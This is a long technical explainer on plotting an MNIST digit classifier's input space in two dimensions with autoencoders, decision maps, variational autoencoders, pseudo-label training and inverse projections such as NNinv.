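# Plotting a digit classifier's 784-dimensional input space in two dimensions with an autoencoder

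## The input space, the classifier and the purpose of the plot

A digit classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes a small grey image and returns one of the ten digits from 0 to 9. Its developers train it on tens of thousands of handwritten examples and test it on several thousand more. Once trained, it returns a digit for any image of the right size, including scribbles, shrunken photographs and random dots. The space of all such images has 784 dimensions, too many to draw. One way to picture it is to use an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each image to a short list of numbers and rebuilds the image from that list. If the list has only two numbers, they can serve as coordinates on a plot. Each point on the plot then corresponds to an image. Colouring each point by the digit the classifier returns for its image divides the plot into regions, with one colour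 for each digit.

### An image as a point with 784 coordinates

Digit classifiers are usually trained on MNIST, a set of 70,000 labelled handwritten digits. LeCun, Cortes and Burges assembled it from two collections of the American standards agency NIST, as they explain in *The MNIST Database*. Census Bureau employees had written one collection, and high-school students had written the other, which was much messier. NIST had meant the tidier collection for training and the messier one for testing. LeCun and colleagues mixed the two so that results would depend less on who had written which part, then split the mixture into 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images with no writer in common. The original scans were pure black and white. Scaling each digit to fit a 20-by-20-pixel box produced the grey edges, and the digit was then placed in a 28-by-28-pixel frame with its centre of mass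 in the middle.

Because of this preparation, MNIST covers only a narrow range of handwritten digit images. Every digit is about the same size, centred and dark on a white background, so even a legible 7 in a corner of the frame is unlike anything in the training set.

Each pixel holds a whole number from 0 (white) to 255 (black), and dividing by 255 scales it to the range from 0 to 1. Reading the pixels row by row turns the image into a list of 28 × 28 = 784 numbers, in which the pixel in row 15 and column 15 is the 407th. Just as two numbers fix a point on a plane and three fix a point in a room, 784 numbers fix a point in a space of 784 dimensions. The *input space* is the set of all these points. It is a 784-dimensional cube, with the all-white image at one corner and the all-black image at the diagonally opposite corner.

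Distances in this cube are a weaker guide to similarity than distances in a room. Christopher Olah's blog post *Visualizing MNIST* (2014) gives the distance between two similar-looking 1s as 4.53 and the distance between two very different digits as 12.0, less than three times as much. (The cube's longest diagonal is 28.) Similar digits can differ in many small ways, and these differences add up over 784 pixels.

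With 256 possible values for each of 784 pixels, there are 256⁷⁸⁴ possible images, or about 10¹⁸⁸⁸. *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick, 2016) makes the same kind of count for larger images and compares it with the number of atoms in the universe, about 10⁷⁸. Even if every pixel had to be pure black or pure white, there would be about 10²³⁶ images. MNIST contains fewer than 10⁵. A neural network also accepts any value between 0 and 1, not only the 256 levels of the file format, so it can label infinitely many points.

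Nearly all the other images in the input space look like television static, because an image picked at random has a random shade in every pixel. *Visualizing MNIST* points out that digits are very rare among such images. The classifier was therefore trained on only a tiny part of its input space.

### What the classifier does with each point

Mathematically, the classifier is a function *f* that assigns one of ten labels to every point *x* of the input space. A neural network does this in two steps. It first computes ten *scores*, also known as logits, one for each digit, and then picks the digit with the highest score. Most networks also convert the scores into ten positive numbers that add up to one, by means of a formula called softmax. If s₀ to s₉ are the scores, the number for digit k is

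pₖ = exp(sₖ) / (exp(s₀) + exp(s₁) + … + exp(s₉)).

The largest of the ten numbers is the *softmax confidence*. It is at least 0.1, because ten numbers that add up to one cannot all be below 0.1.

The exponential function makes confidence rise steeply as the top score's lead grows. If nine digits have equal scores and the tenth leads them by 2 points, its confidence is 45 per cent. With a lead of 5 points it is 94 per cent, and with a lead of 7 points it is above 99. Confidence depends only on the differences between scores, so scores of 5 and 0 give the same confidence as scores of −95 and −100. An image that fits every digit badly can therefore still get a confidence near 100 per cent if it fits one of them a little less badly than the rest. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, describe softmax confidence as a relative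 score, which ranks the known labels against each other but does not show whether any of them is suitable. *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models* (2025) describes this as the lack of a "none of the above".

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, trained a small network on MNIST that misread only 1.69 per cent of the test digits. When they fed it random noise drawn from a bell curve, its average confidence was 91 per cent, higher than the 86 per cent it averaged on the test digits it misread. The confidence value was therefore misleading by itself, but it was still useful for ranking images, because a randomly chosen test digit had a 90 per cent chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen image of this noise.

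More capable networks still have this problem. Chen and colleagues tested classifiers on photographs of aircraft types missing from the label set, and looked at the cases where the classifier was at least 90 per cent confident. A simple confidence threshold accepted 48 per cent of these cases as known types when an older network supplied the image features, and 87 per cent when a stronger, more recent network supplied them.

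A developer who wants a classifier to abstain has to build that in. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to 1970 and defines such a model as one that outputs either an ordinary label or a special symbol for rejection. The paper separates two reasons for rejecting an image. The image may be ambiguous, such as a scrawl halfway between a 4 and a 9, or it may be novel, meaning too unlike the training data for any prediction to be safe. *Finite Gaussian Neurons* (2023) describes a network for MNIST that addresses novelty. An ordinary network gave most random images a confidence above 50 per cent, whereas the modified and retrained network gave almost all of them the minimum of 10 per cent. Abstaining can also mean rejecting images of known types. At one setting, the method that Chen and colleagues propose cut the false acceptances on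 aircraft to 7 per cent but rejected 70 per cent of the images of known types.

The *decision zone* of a digit is the set of all images that *f* labels as that digit. Every image gets exactly one label, so the ten zones fill the input space without overlapping. A plot of them therefore needs ten colours and has no blank areas. A classifier with a reject option would need an eleventh colour. Nearly all of the space is static, so at least some of the zones must consist almost entirely of images that nobody would read as a digit.

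A *decision boundary* is the surface where two zones meet. The two highest scores are equal there, so the confidence cannot exceed 50 per cent. The boundary has 783 dimensions, one fewer than the input space, just as a border on a flat paper map is a one-dimensional line. Rodrigues, Espadoto and colleagues (2019), in *Constructing and Visualizing High-Quality Classifier Decision Boundary Maps*, note that logistic regression, a simple linear method, can only produce flat boundaries, while those of a convolutional network (the standard design for images) can be arbitrarily complicated. A zone may also consist of several separate pieces.

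### From the input space to the plane and back

Plotting the input space requires reducing its 784 dimensions to two. A *projection* is any method that assigns high-dimensional points positions on a plane, ideally placing similar images near each other. An *inverse projection* turns each point of the plane into an image.

An inverse projection cannot fully reverse a projection that sends different points to the same spot. *Fundamental Limitations of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps* (Wang and Telea, 2024) gives the example of a sphere flattened onto a plane. A point on the front and a point on the back land on the same spot, and no rule that uses only that spot can recover both. Such overlaps are unavoidable when 784 dimensions are reduced to two, so an inverse projection can at best return something close to the images that landed there.

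An *autoencoder* maps in both directions. Its first half, the *encoder* *e*, maps an image *x* to a short list of numbers *z*, the *latent code*. Its second half, the *decoder* *g*, maps a code back to an image. Training adjusts the two halves together so that *g*(*e*(*x*)) is close to *x*, and *LatentGandr* (2026) counts autoencoders among the first attempts at inverse projection for this reason. If the latent code has two numbers, *e* is a projection and *g* is an inverse projection. The encoder also has the practical advantage that it can place any image, while some other projections can place only the images they started from.

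### Scatter plots and decision maps

The autoencoder and classifier can be used to make two different kinds of plot, which are easy to confuse because both show coloured areas on a plane. The older kind is the *scatter plot*, which shows a dot at *e*(*x*) for each image *x* in a dataset, usually coloured by digit. Dots of one colour tend to form clusters, and a stray dot of another colour inside a cluster often indicates a mistake by the classifier. But a scatter plot of the MNIST test set shows only those 10,000 images. Rodrigues and colleagues object that it leaves the space between the dots blank, so the viewer has to guess where the decision boundaries run.

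A *decision map* colours every point of the plane. For each point *z*, the decoder produces the image *g*(*z*), the classifier labels it, and the point takes the colour of *f*(*g*(*z*)). The maps in *ShapDBM* (Watkin, Archambault and Telea, 2026) measure 500 by 500 pixels, so each map requires 250,000 synthetic images, none of them taken from the dataset. Wang and Telea distinguish projections, which visualise sets, from decision maps, which visualise functions. A scatter plot shows some data, whereas a decision map shows how the classifier labels the images that one particular decoder can make.

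The map and the scatter plot can disagree even where there are plenty of dots. Watkin and colleagues mapped a classifier for house numbers in street photographs and found three separate zones for the digit 3, where the scatter plot had suggested two. Dots in a crowded scatter plot hide one another, so the visible colour depends on which dot the software drew last, whereas each pixel on a map has a single colour. Clicking through the zones showed that they differed in brightness, with light digits on a dark background in one and dark digits on a light background in another. The researchers then trained a new classifier, using only the digits' outlines for the two affected classes, and accuracy rose by 1.3 per cent.

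A developer can use a decision map to look for zones that are in pieces, boundaries that run close to important examples, or areas that need more training images. *LCIP* (Wang, Dennig and colleagues, 2026) lists further uses, including labelling new training data cheaply and studying how well a classifier withstands deliberate attacks.

### What "no data" can mean

People who see such a map for the first time are likely to look at the areas without dots and ask what label the classifier gives where there are no data. This question can mean two things, and the map shows the answer to only one of them.

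In the first meaning, "where there are no data" refers to a place on the plane. Between and around the clusters are *gaps*, areas where no real image lands. The decoder still produces an image for every point in a gap and the classifier still labels it, so the map has a colour there. The colour is correct in the sense that *f* gives that label to that image, but there is no real image to compare the decoded one with. Wang and colleagues point out that one can measure the error of an inverse projection only where a real image has landed, although inverse projections are most useful in the gaps. The decoded image may be a plausible digit, a blend of two digits or a grey smear, and the viewer cannot tell which from the colour alone.

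In its second meaning, the phrase refers to a place in the input space. The plane has two dimensions and the input space has 784, so as *z* runs over the whole plane, *g*(*z*) traces out only a thin curved sheet there, called the *decoded surface*. The map shows the labels on that sheet. Wang and Telea confirmed this first with three-dimensional data, where they could draw the sheet and the space around it in one picture. An image off the sheet has no pixel on the map, so one has to give it to the classifier directly to learn its label.

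Almost all images of static lie off the sheet of images that the decoder can produce. So do most real digits, because an autoencoder with a two-number code seldom rebuilds an image exactly. In a scatter plot drawn over a decision map, the dot for image *x* is at *e*(*x*), its position from the encoder. The colour under the dot is *f*(*g*(*e*(*x*))), the label of the rebuilt image, which may differ from *f*(*x*), the label of the original. If the autoencoder turns a hastily written 4 into something more like a 9, the dot can sit in the zone for 9 even though the classifier labels the original correctly. The encoder also gives static a position, possibly in the middle of a cluster of 3s, and the colour there is not evidence of how the classifier labels the static.

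## Training an autoencoder with a two-number code

Researchers had known since the 1980s that a neural network could in principle compress images by learning to rebuild them, but networks with many layers were very hard to train. Hinton and Salakhutdinov got round this in *Reducing the Dimensionality of Data with Neural Networks* (2006) by training in two stages. They first trained the layers one at a time, each on the output of the one before. Then they joined the layers into an encoder and a mirror-image decoder and adjusted all the weights together. Without the first stage, a deep autoencoder they trained on drawings of curves output the average of the training set for every image.

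To plot MNIST, Hinton and Salakhutdinov used an encoder with layers of 1,000, 500, 250 and finally 2 units. They compared the result with a plot from principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method that finds the plane along which the images vary most and projects each image onto it. They judged the autoencoder's plot to be better, but only by eye. For codes of 30 numbers, they reported an average squared error per image of 3.00 for the autoencoder and 13.87 for PCA.

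PCA is the simplest kind of autoencoder. An autoencoder with a linear encoder and a linear decoder finds the same plane as PCA, as Pottier, Lesueur and Thorin (2026) note in *Partially Linear Autoencoders for Manifold Learning and Dimensionality Reduction*. Nonlinear layers in the decoder let the decoded surface bend, so it can pass closer to the real digits.

A network of this size no longer needs two-stage training. The public notebook *Autoencoder on mnist using 2d latent space*, from probml, trains one from random weights, completing 30 passes through 20,000 digits in about a minute.

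### The procedure

The developer first chooses the layer sizes. An encoder for MNIST can have layers of 784, 512, 128 and 2 units, and the decoder can have the same layers in reverse. Each unit computes a weighted sum of all the units in the layer before it and adds a constant. A layer with *m* inputs and *n* outputs therefore has *mn* + *n* adjustable numbers, or parameters. The encoder has 401,920 + 65,664 + 258 = 467,842 parameters, and the decoder has 468,624.

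The middle layers then replace every negative sum with zero, an operation called ReLU. The two code units should skip ReLU so that codes can take any value. At the output, an S-shaped function called a sigmoid keeps each pixel between 0 and 1.

The code layer is easy to restrict by accident. Wellesley College's *Autoencoders*, a set of course slides, builds a small 784-64-2-64-784 network in one line with the Python library scikit-learn, which applies one activation function, ReLU by default, to every hidden layer, including the code. With ReLU, neither number in the code can be negative, so all the dots fall in one quarter of the plane and many may pile up along its edges.

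Training lowers the average squared difference between the images and their rebuilt versions. For *N* training images this *loss* is

L = (1 / 784N) Σᵢ ‖g(e(xᵢ)) − xᵢ‖².

Training does not use the digit labels. The program takes a batch of images, runs them through the encoder and decoder, calculates how the loss would change with each parameter, and adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The probml notebook uses batches of 256 images and Adam, a common version of this method that adapts the step size for each parameter. The loss fell from 0.103 in the first pass through the training data to 0.060 in the second and 0.042 in the thirtieth, when it was barely changing.

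A low training loss does not guarantee good results on new images, so the developer should keep some images out of training. Hinton and Salakhutdinov held back 10,000 of the 60,000 training images to decide how long to train, chose 200 passes, and then retrained on all 60,000. They found no overfitting on the digits, meaning that the error on the held-back images did not start to rise while the training error was still falling.

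Finally, the developer encodes the test images and draws the scatter plot. ConvNetJS, a browser demonstration, draws such a plot during training, and in its example an 8 is placed at (0.5, 0.9). Hinton and Salakhutdinov also made a version that replaces the dots with small pictures of the digits, leaving out any picture that would overlap one already drawn. Unlike coloured dots, the pictures can show whether the layout follows slant or stroke thickness.

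### Why the decoded images are blurred

MNIST digits vary in 7 to 15 independent ways, according to most of the estimates that Pottier and colleagues collected, so a two-number code has to leave out most of them. Images that differ only in the omitted ways get the same or nearly the same code, and the decoder can produce only one image for all of them.

The decoder minimizes the squared error by outputting, for each code, the pixel-by-pixel average of the training images that share it. Suppose that *n* training images share a code and that a certain pixel has the values x₁ to xₙ in them. If the decoder outputs *y* for this pixel, the pixel adds Σ(xᵢ − y)² to the error. The derivative with respect to *y* is −2Σ(xᵢ − y), which is zero when *y* is the average of x₁ to xₙ. The same holds for every pixel.

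Take a pixel that is 1 in 60 per cent of these images and 0 in the other 40 per cent. An output of *y* has an average squared error of

0.6(1 − y)² + 0.4y².

Pure black (*y* = 1) gives an error of 0.40 and pure white (*y* = 0) gives 0.60. The lowest possible error is 0.24, at *y* = 0.6, so the decoder makes the pixel grey.

Some 9s and open-topped 4s may share a code, though only the 9s have a stroke closing the top. If 60 per cent of the images at that code are 9s and the rest are open-topped 4s, the decoded image shows that stroke in 60 per cent grey. The classifier's label for the decoded image sets the colour of the decision map at that point, even though nobody wrote that digit and its label may not match that of any image in the average.

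Two images rarely have the same code, but the decoder still averages images whose codes are close together. It is a continuous function with a limited number of parameters, so it cannot switch between very different images over the tiny distances between neighbouring codes.

Cross-entropy, another common loss, leads to the same grey. For the pixel above, it equals −0.6 ln *y* − 0.4 ln(1 − *y*), which is also lowest at *y* = 0.6. Hinton and Salakhutdinov mention that squared pixel error is known to be a weak measure of how similar two pictures look to a person. A crisp digit whose thin strokes are slightly out of place can have a larger error than a grey smear.

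Pottier and colleagues measured how the error on MNIST depends on the length of the code. They scaled their results so that the worst network, which had a one-number code, scored 1,000. They tested codes of 8 and 16 numbers, but not 10.

| Numbers in the code | Autoencoder | Linear autoencoder (equivalent to PCA) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 736 | 914 |
| 8 | 340 | 602 |
| 16 | 183 | 434 |
| 32 | 99 | 273 |

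The error with a two-number code is more than seven times the error with a 32-number code. A ten-number code would presumably have an error between 183 and 340. With two numbers, the autoencoder's error is only about a fifth lower than PCA's.

*Self-supervised Dimensionality Reduction with Neural Networks and Pseudo-labeling* (Espadoto, Hirata and Telea, 2021) reports a mean squared error of 0.0440 per pixel on 1,000 test digits for a two-number autoencoder trained on 5,000 digits. Over 784 pixels, this puts a typical rebuilt digit about 5.9 away from its original in the input space, which is farther than the 4.53 between the two similar-looking 1s in *Visualizing MNIST*.

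Researchers who do not need a plot use much longer codes. *Pythae* (2022), a benchmark of autoencoders, tested no code shorter than 16 numbers. Its plain autoencoders rebuilt MNIST digits best with 512 numbers and generated new digits best with 16.

### Faults in the layout

The loss depends on the rebuilt images and not on where their codes lie. Let *T* be any reversible rearrangement of the plane, such as a rotation or a stretch. An encoder that outputs T(e(x)), paired with a decoder that outputs g(T⁻¹(z)), rebuilds every image exactly as before, because

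g(T⁻¹(T(e(x)))) = g(e(x)).

*Latent Space Data Assimilation by using Deep Learning* (2021) likewise notes that there is no reason for an autoencoder's latent space to be unique. Layouts therefore change with the random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights. The 3s may be at the top left after one training run and at the bottom right after the next, with different digits beside them. The size of a zone on the map is also arbitrary, since stretching the map can double it without changing any decoded image. In the MNIST plot that Espadoto and colleagues made with a plain autoencoder, distances between dots had almost no correlation (0.009) with distances between images. So it is worth training with several seeds and relying only on features that recur.

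Other faults show up in a single plot. The 4s and 9s may share one patch of the plane, where the decoded images have the faint top stroke described above. Nothing in the loss limits the size of the codes, so some digits can form long, thin spokes that leave much of the frame empty. If the decoded image is the same everywhere, training has failed in the way Hinton and Salakhutdinov saw with their curves.

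Groups of images that overlap on the plane may still be quite different. Pottier and colleagues filmed 477 frames of an office with a camera that turned through more than a full circle. In principle, these frames form a closed loop in the input space, and a loop can be drawn on a plane without crossing itself. But the curve formed by the autoencoders' codes crossed itself several times, so quite different views of the room had the same code. Crossings became rarer when the researchers added a loss term that pulled the codes of neighbouring frames together and pushed randomly chosen codes apart.

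A simpler way to get a more orderly layout is to use a linear encoder and keep the nonlinear decoder. A linear encoder cannot twist or fold the input space, although it can still map different images to the same point. On MNIST with a two-number code, switching to a linear encoder raised the error only from 736 to 774 on the scale in the table.

### The variational autoencoder

Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced an autoencoder whose loss also depends on where the codes lie. The variational autoencoder, or VAE, gives each image a small cloud of possible codes instead of a single point. Training handles each image as follows:

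1. The encoder outputs a centre μ and a spread σ for each latent dimension, which makes four numbers for a plot in two dimensions.
2. The program draws a random number ε for each dimension from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and computes the code z = μ + σε.
3. The decoder turns *z* into an image, and the program computes the reconstruction error.
4. The program adds the penalty ½Σ(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²), summed over the latent dimensions, and adjusts the parameters to lower the total.

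All the randomness is in ε, so the program can still calculate how the loss changes with μ and σ. To plot an image after training, one normally uses its μ without the noise.

The penalty measures how far the image's cloud is from the *prior*, a standard bell curve centred on the origin. In each dimension it is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1. Moving the centre to μ = 3 while keeping σ = 1 raises it to 4.5. Shrinking the spread to σ = 0.1 while keeping μ = 0 raises it to 1.8, and it grows without limit as the spread approaches zero.

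This reduces the gaps between clusters in two ways. The μ² term pulls the clusters towards the origin, and the ln σ² term stops the clouds from shrinking to points. Because the code is a random draw, the decoder has to rebuild an image reasonably well from most of its cloud. Where the clouds of two clusters overlap, the decoded images change gradually from one digit to the other. The decoded images are also blurrier, because more images share each code when clouds overlap and the decoder averages over them. The lack of gaps in a VAE plot is therefore partly a product of the penalty, and it does not show that the digits have few gaps between them in the input space.

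The prior also suggests which part of the plane to plot. If the codes follow it, about 95 per cent of the values in each dimension lie between −1.96 and 1.96, and a square from −3 to 3 contains over 99 per cent of the codes. Kingma and Welling spaced their points evenly on a square from 0 to 1 and converted each coordinate with the inverse of the bell curve's cumulative distribution. This turns 0.05 into −1.64, 0.5 into 0 and 0.95 into 1.64. Equal areas of the plot then cover equal shares of the prior's probability, so the centre, where codes are densest, gets more room.

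Trained codes follow the prior only roughly, so it makes sense to plot the test images' codes before setting the plot's limits. A plain autoencoder has no prior. The probml notebook sets the edges of its grid at the smallest and largest codes among 5,000 test images, so a single outlier can stretch the whole grid.

When a VAE's penalty outweighs the reconstruction error, the encoder outputs μ near 0 and σ near 1 for every image, so the code carries no information. This fault is called posterior collapse. If it happens in one of the two dimensions, the dots lie almost on a line. If it happens in both, they form a small clump at the origin, and the decoder gives the same blurred image everywhere. *Entropic Auto-Encoding via Implicit Free-Energy Minimization* (2026) counts a dimension as active only if the variance of μ across images is above 0.01.

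Kingma and Welling's formula sums the reconstruction error over all 784 pixels. A programmer who averages the error instead, without also dividing the penalty by 784, makes the penalty 784 times too strong relative to the error, which can cause collapse.

Even a VAE that trains well may place 4s and 9s on top of each other, since the penalty packs all ten digits around the origin. Its layout still varies with the seed. The prior fixes the centre and the rough scale, but a mirror image or a quarter turn of the layout has the same loss.

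### Training with labels or pseudo-labels

Espadoto and colleagues suggest that autoencoders separate clusters poorly because their training does not use information about which images are neighbours. Their method, self-supervised network projection (SSNP), supplies some of that information through labels. It first runs a clustering algorithm such as K-means, which sorts the training images into a chosen number of groups by distance. The researchers used twice as many groups as classes, so 20 for the ten digits. Each image's group number becomes its *pseudo-label*.

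SSNP then trains an autoencoder with an extra output that predicts the pseudo-label from the two-number code. The loss is the sum of the reconstruction error and the error in predicting the label. After training, the network splits into an encoder, a decoder and a small classifier, which is separate from the classifier *f* that the decision map is meant to show. The true digit labels can replace the pseudo-labels.

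The researchers compared the resulting plots on several measures. *Neighbourhood hit* is the average share of a dot's three nearest neighbours that show the same digit. *Trustworthiness* is lower when dots close together on the plane come from images that were not close in the input space. Both have a maximum of 1. The MNIST results include t-SNE, a projection that is designed to keep near neighbours together and uses no labels.

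| Method | Neighbourhood hit | Trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 0.726 | 0.887 |
| SSNP with K-means pseudo-labels | 0.767 | 0.882 |
| SSNP with true labels | 0.986 | 0.774 |
| t-SNE | 0.944 | 0.985 |

Pseudo-labels improved the separation a little and barely affected trustworthiness. True labels separated the digits almost completely, but neighbouring dots were less often neighbours in the input space. Training with true labels pushed different digits apart, so the space between the clusters is partly a result of the labels. A handwritten digit that looks halfway between a 4 and a 9 can land well inside one of the two clusters. The t-SNE plot scored well on both measures, but t-SNE has no decoder, so a developer who wants to use its layout has to train networks to reproduce it.

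A plot of the training images can make the separation between digits look better than it is. The version with true labels classified 98.4 per cent of its training digits correctly but only 94.2 per cent of the test digits. Rebuilt images were also slightly worse than a plain autoencoder's. With K-means pseudo-labels, the reconstruction error on the test images was 0.0480, compared with 0.0440 for the plain autoencoder.

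SSNP plots often look like a star, with each cluster stretched into a spoke. Espadoto and colleagues believe that the label-predicting output causes this by placing clear-cut images near the tips and images that lie near a boundary between groups close to the centre. The most ambiguous images then crowd into a small area, while the wide wedges between the spokes are empty. Errors in the clustering also affect the plot. If K-means puts some 4s and 9s in one group, the pseudo-labels don't help separate them, and if it splits the 1s by slant, the plot may show two clusters of 1s.

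In *Supervised Dimensionality Reduction and Image Classification Utilizing Convolutional Autoencoders*, Nellas, Tasoulis and colleagues (2022) alternate between the two aims instead of adding the errors together. For each batch, they adjust the network first to rebuild the images and then to predict the true labels. They describe the resulting latent space as optimised for classification, so one would expect the training to produce well-separated clusters.

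Later work also uses pseudo-labels. Oliveira, Espadoto and colleagues, in *Improving Self-Supervised Dimensionality Reduction*, describe SSNP's procedure as involved and explore its settings and different ways of producing the labels. *Inductive Self-Supervised Dimensionality Reduction for Image Retrieval* uses cluster labels to build a projection that can place new images in a growing collection. SDBM, a method for drawing decision maps, uses SSNP for both projection and inverse projection. Anyone who trains with labels can also train a plain autoencoder on the same images with several seeds. If two digits overlap in every plain plot but are cleanly separated in the labelled one, the separation probably comes from the labels.

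## Starting from a longer code or another projection

Pottier and colleagues found that, on MNIST, an autoencoder with a 16-number code has about a quarter of the error of one with a two-number code. But a 16-number code can't be plotted directly on a plane. One solution is to plot a flat slice through the space of codes. Another is to arrange the images on the plane with a separate projection method, then train a network to turn points on that plane into images.

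### Plotting two latent dimensions at a time

A slice needs no further training. The developer chooses two latent dimensions as the axes and holds the other 14 at fixed values. For each point on the plot, the program puts the point's two coordinates into the code, decodes all 16 numbers and colours the point as on any other decision map.

A code of *n* numbers has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of dimensions, which is 120 pairs for 16 numbers and 496 for 32. Drawing all 120 maps at 500 by 500 pixels would require decoding 30 million images. At 50 by 50 pixels, it would require 300,000, a little more than the 250,000 for one full-sized map, so a sheet of 120 small maps is a quick way to find the pairs worth drawing at full size.

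A developer can also rank the dimensions before plotting. In a variational autoencoder, the developer first discards the inactive dimensions, since changing them doesn't change the image. For each remaining dimension, the program takes the codes of several hundred test images, raises that one number by a standard deviation, and counts how often the classifier's label for the decoded image changes. Moving along the two dimensions with the highest counts probably crosses the most decision boundaries. To study how the classifier confuses 4s and 9s, the developer would count only changes between those two labels.

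The individual code dimensions in a plain autoencoder have no special status, because the decoder can undo any rotation of the codes. The direction that turns a 4 into a 9 may combine several dimensions. Running PCA on the codes partly solves this problem, and the developer can use two of the directions it finds as axes. The first two do not always separate every group. In *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, a review of projection methods, De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) plotted 3,450 human genotypes with PCA and found that one group of people overlapped with others on the first two components but was separate on the third. They say it is common to plot further pairs of components.

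The values chosen for the other 14 numbers matter as much as the choice of axes. In a variational autoencoder, hardly any real digit has a code near the slice where all 14 are zero, although zero seems the natural choice because it is the centre of the prior. If the codes follow the prior, the squared distance from a code to this slice is the sum of 14 squared draws from a standard normal distribution, which averages 14. A typical code is therefore about 3.7 away from the slice, and only about one in a million is within a distance of 1. A map of this slice therefore shows the labels of images that are average in 14 respects at once.

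The alternative is to take the 14 values from the code of a real image. The slice then passes through the rebuilt version of that image, and the map shows how its label changes as two of its 16 numbers change. Another image gives a slice with different boundaries, so it helps to draw several for each digit. Plotting test images as dots on any of these maps is misleading, because the colour under each dot belongs to an image that has the test image's two plotted numbers but the slice's values for the other 14.

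Sliders let the user explore a longer code without a fixed pair of axes. Each latent dimension gets a slider, and the program redraws the decoded image and its label whenever one moves. Sliders can also control the 14 fixed values behind a map, so that the map changes as the user drags them. They can reach any code, but the user sees only one image or one slice at a time and has to remember the rest. *Visualizing MNIST* has an interactive plot that lets the reader pick any two of the 784 pixels as axes, and it has the same limitation. Some pairs separate many of the 0s from the 9s, but Olah concludes that nobody can understand images two pixels at a time. Latent slices are more useful because a latent dimension carries far more information than a pixel, but each slice still shows only two dimensions.

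Sliders are easier to use if each has a known effect. A programmer can arrange this in a variational autoencoder with ten latent dimensions, one for each digit. When the training image is a 3, the program lets the error signal reach the encoder only through the dimension for 3, so the encoder has to learn to describe 3s with that dimension. Moving the slider for 3 then tends to make the image more or less like a 3. A map with the dimensions for 3 and 8 as axes gives a direct view of the boundary between those digits. The tidy arrangement is partly a result of the labels, as it is with SSNP, because the program uses them to pick the dimension even though the loss doesn't contain them.

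### Flattening with PCA, t-SNE or UMAP

A projection gives every image in the dataset a position on the plot, whereas a slice misses nearly all of them. The projection can start from the raw pixels or from an autoencoder's codes. *Machine Learning for Scientific Visualization* (2025) starts from codes to plot ensembles of scientific data. Most of the autoencoders it tested could not reconstruct their inputs reasonably well from two numbers, so it used longer codes and then projected them to two dimensions. UMAP consistently gave better layouts than t-SNE or PCA in that study.

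PCA preserves as much of the variance as a flat projection can. It also comes with an exact formula for the way back. If *m* is the average image and u₁ and u₂ are the two principal directions, the image for the point (a, b) is

g(a, b) = m + a·u₁ + b·u₂.

The decoded surface is a flat plane through the input space, and some of its images have pixel values below 0 or above 1, which the program has to clip. PCA loses everything outside the two directions it keeps, so very different images can land on the same spot. On MNIST, the first direction sends 1s to one side and 0s to the other, but *Visualizing MNIST* shows that the other digits do not line up neatly.

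t-SNE preserves neighbours rather than variance. For each image, it gives the other images weights that fall off so steeply with distance that a few dozen close neighbours get nearly all the weight. It then moves the dots around the plane until weights computed from their positions match the first set as well as possible. All the dots repel each other, but those of neighbouring images also attract each other. On MNIST this separates the digits into clusters and can also reveal order within a cluster. In Olah's plot, for example, the 1s run from forward-leaning to slightly backward-leaning.

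However, the distances between clusters and their arrangement mean little. The dots can also get stuck. In one of Olah's runs, with 1,000 images, the 0s formed two clusters that could not join because a cluster of 6s lay between them. On a decision map, this could make the zone for 0 appear to be in two pieces. Clusters can look more separate than they are. De Bodt and colleagues warn that in t-SNE and UMAP plots of genotypes, a child with parents from different continents may appear inside one cluster rather than between the two. The same could happen to an ambiguous digit, as it can with SSNP.

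UMAP works on similar principles but attracts neighbours more strongly, which makes the clusters tighter. It also leaves large empty areas between them. In *MultiInv*, Blumberg, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out that in those areas an inverse projection has to extrapolate far from any known image.

De Bodt and colleagues scored six projection methods on text, genotypes and two sets of cells. The t-SNE plots kept the largest share of each point's ten nearest neighbours. PCA and multidimensional scaling, which tries to reproduce all pairwise distances, had the highest correlation between distances on the plane and distances in the data.

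t-SNE has a more basic limitation for decision maps. A run on 10,000 images adjusts the two coordinates of each dot and outputs only those 20,000 numbers. It produces no encoder to place image 10,001, and running t-SNE again with that image included may move all the others. It also produces no decoder, because t-SNE uses the images only to calculate distances and never generates images.

The openTSNE library can add new points to an existing t-SNE plot. UMAP can also place unseen images, which is one reason *InfoCIR* (2026), an image-search tool, uses it instead of t-SNE. UMAP also has a built-in inverse.

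### Learning the way back from a finished layout

Once a projection has placed the training images, an inverse projection has to generate images for the positions between them. An early method, iLAMP (2012), finds the training images plotted nearest to a chosen point and computes a new image from them with a local rule. As the point moves, the new image can change abruptly when one neighbour replaces another. On a decision map, these jumps can produce jagged boundaries that don't come from the classifier.

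Radial basis functions give smoother results. The method picks a number of control points z₁, z₂, … on the plane and computes

g(z) = Σₖ wₖ φ(‖z − zₖ‖),

where φ is a fixed function of distance and each wₖ is a list of 784 numbers. The program solves for these lists so that the formula returns the right image at every control point. *LatentGandr* notes that this approach has proved effective for making extra training data.

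Espadoto, Rodrigues and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Learning Inverse Multidimensional Projections*, trained a neural network for the job instead. Their method, NNinv, has three steps:

1. Project a sample of images onto the plane with any method, such as t-SNE.
2. Train a network to output each image from its two coordinates, with the mean squared error as the loss.
3. Compare the network's output with the originals for images that it did not see in training.

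The network has four hidden layers of 2,048 units and a sigmoid output for each pixel. For MNIST, it has about 14.2 million parameters, about 30 times as many as the 2-128-512-784 decoder described earlier. Training took about 150 passes through the data on average.

On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format, NNinv had a lower error than iLAMP or radial basis functions. It was also about ten times as fast as radial basis functions and nearly a hundred times as fast as iLAMP when decoding 40,000 points or more. A map of 250,000 pixels took seconds instead of minutes.

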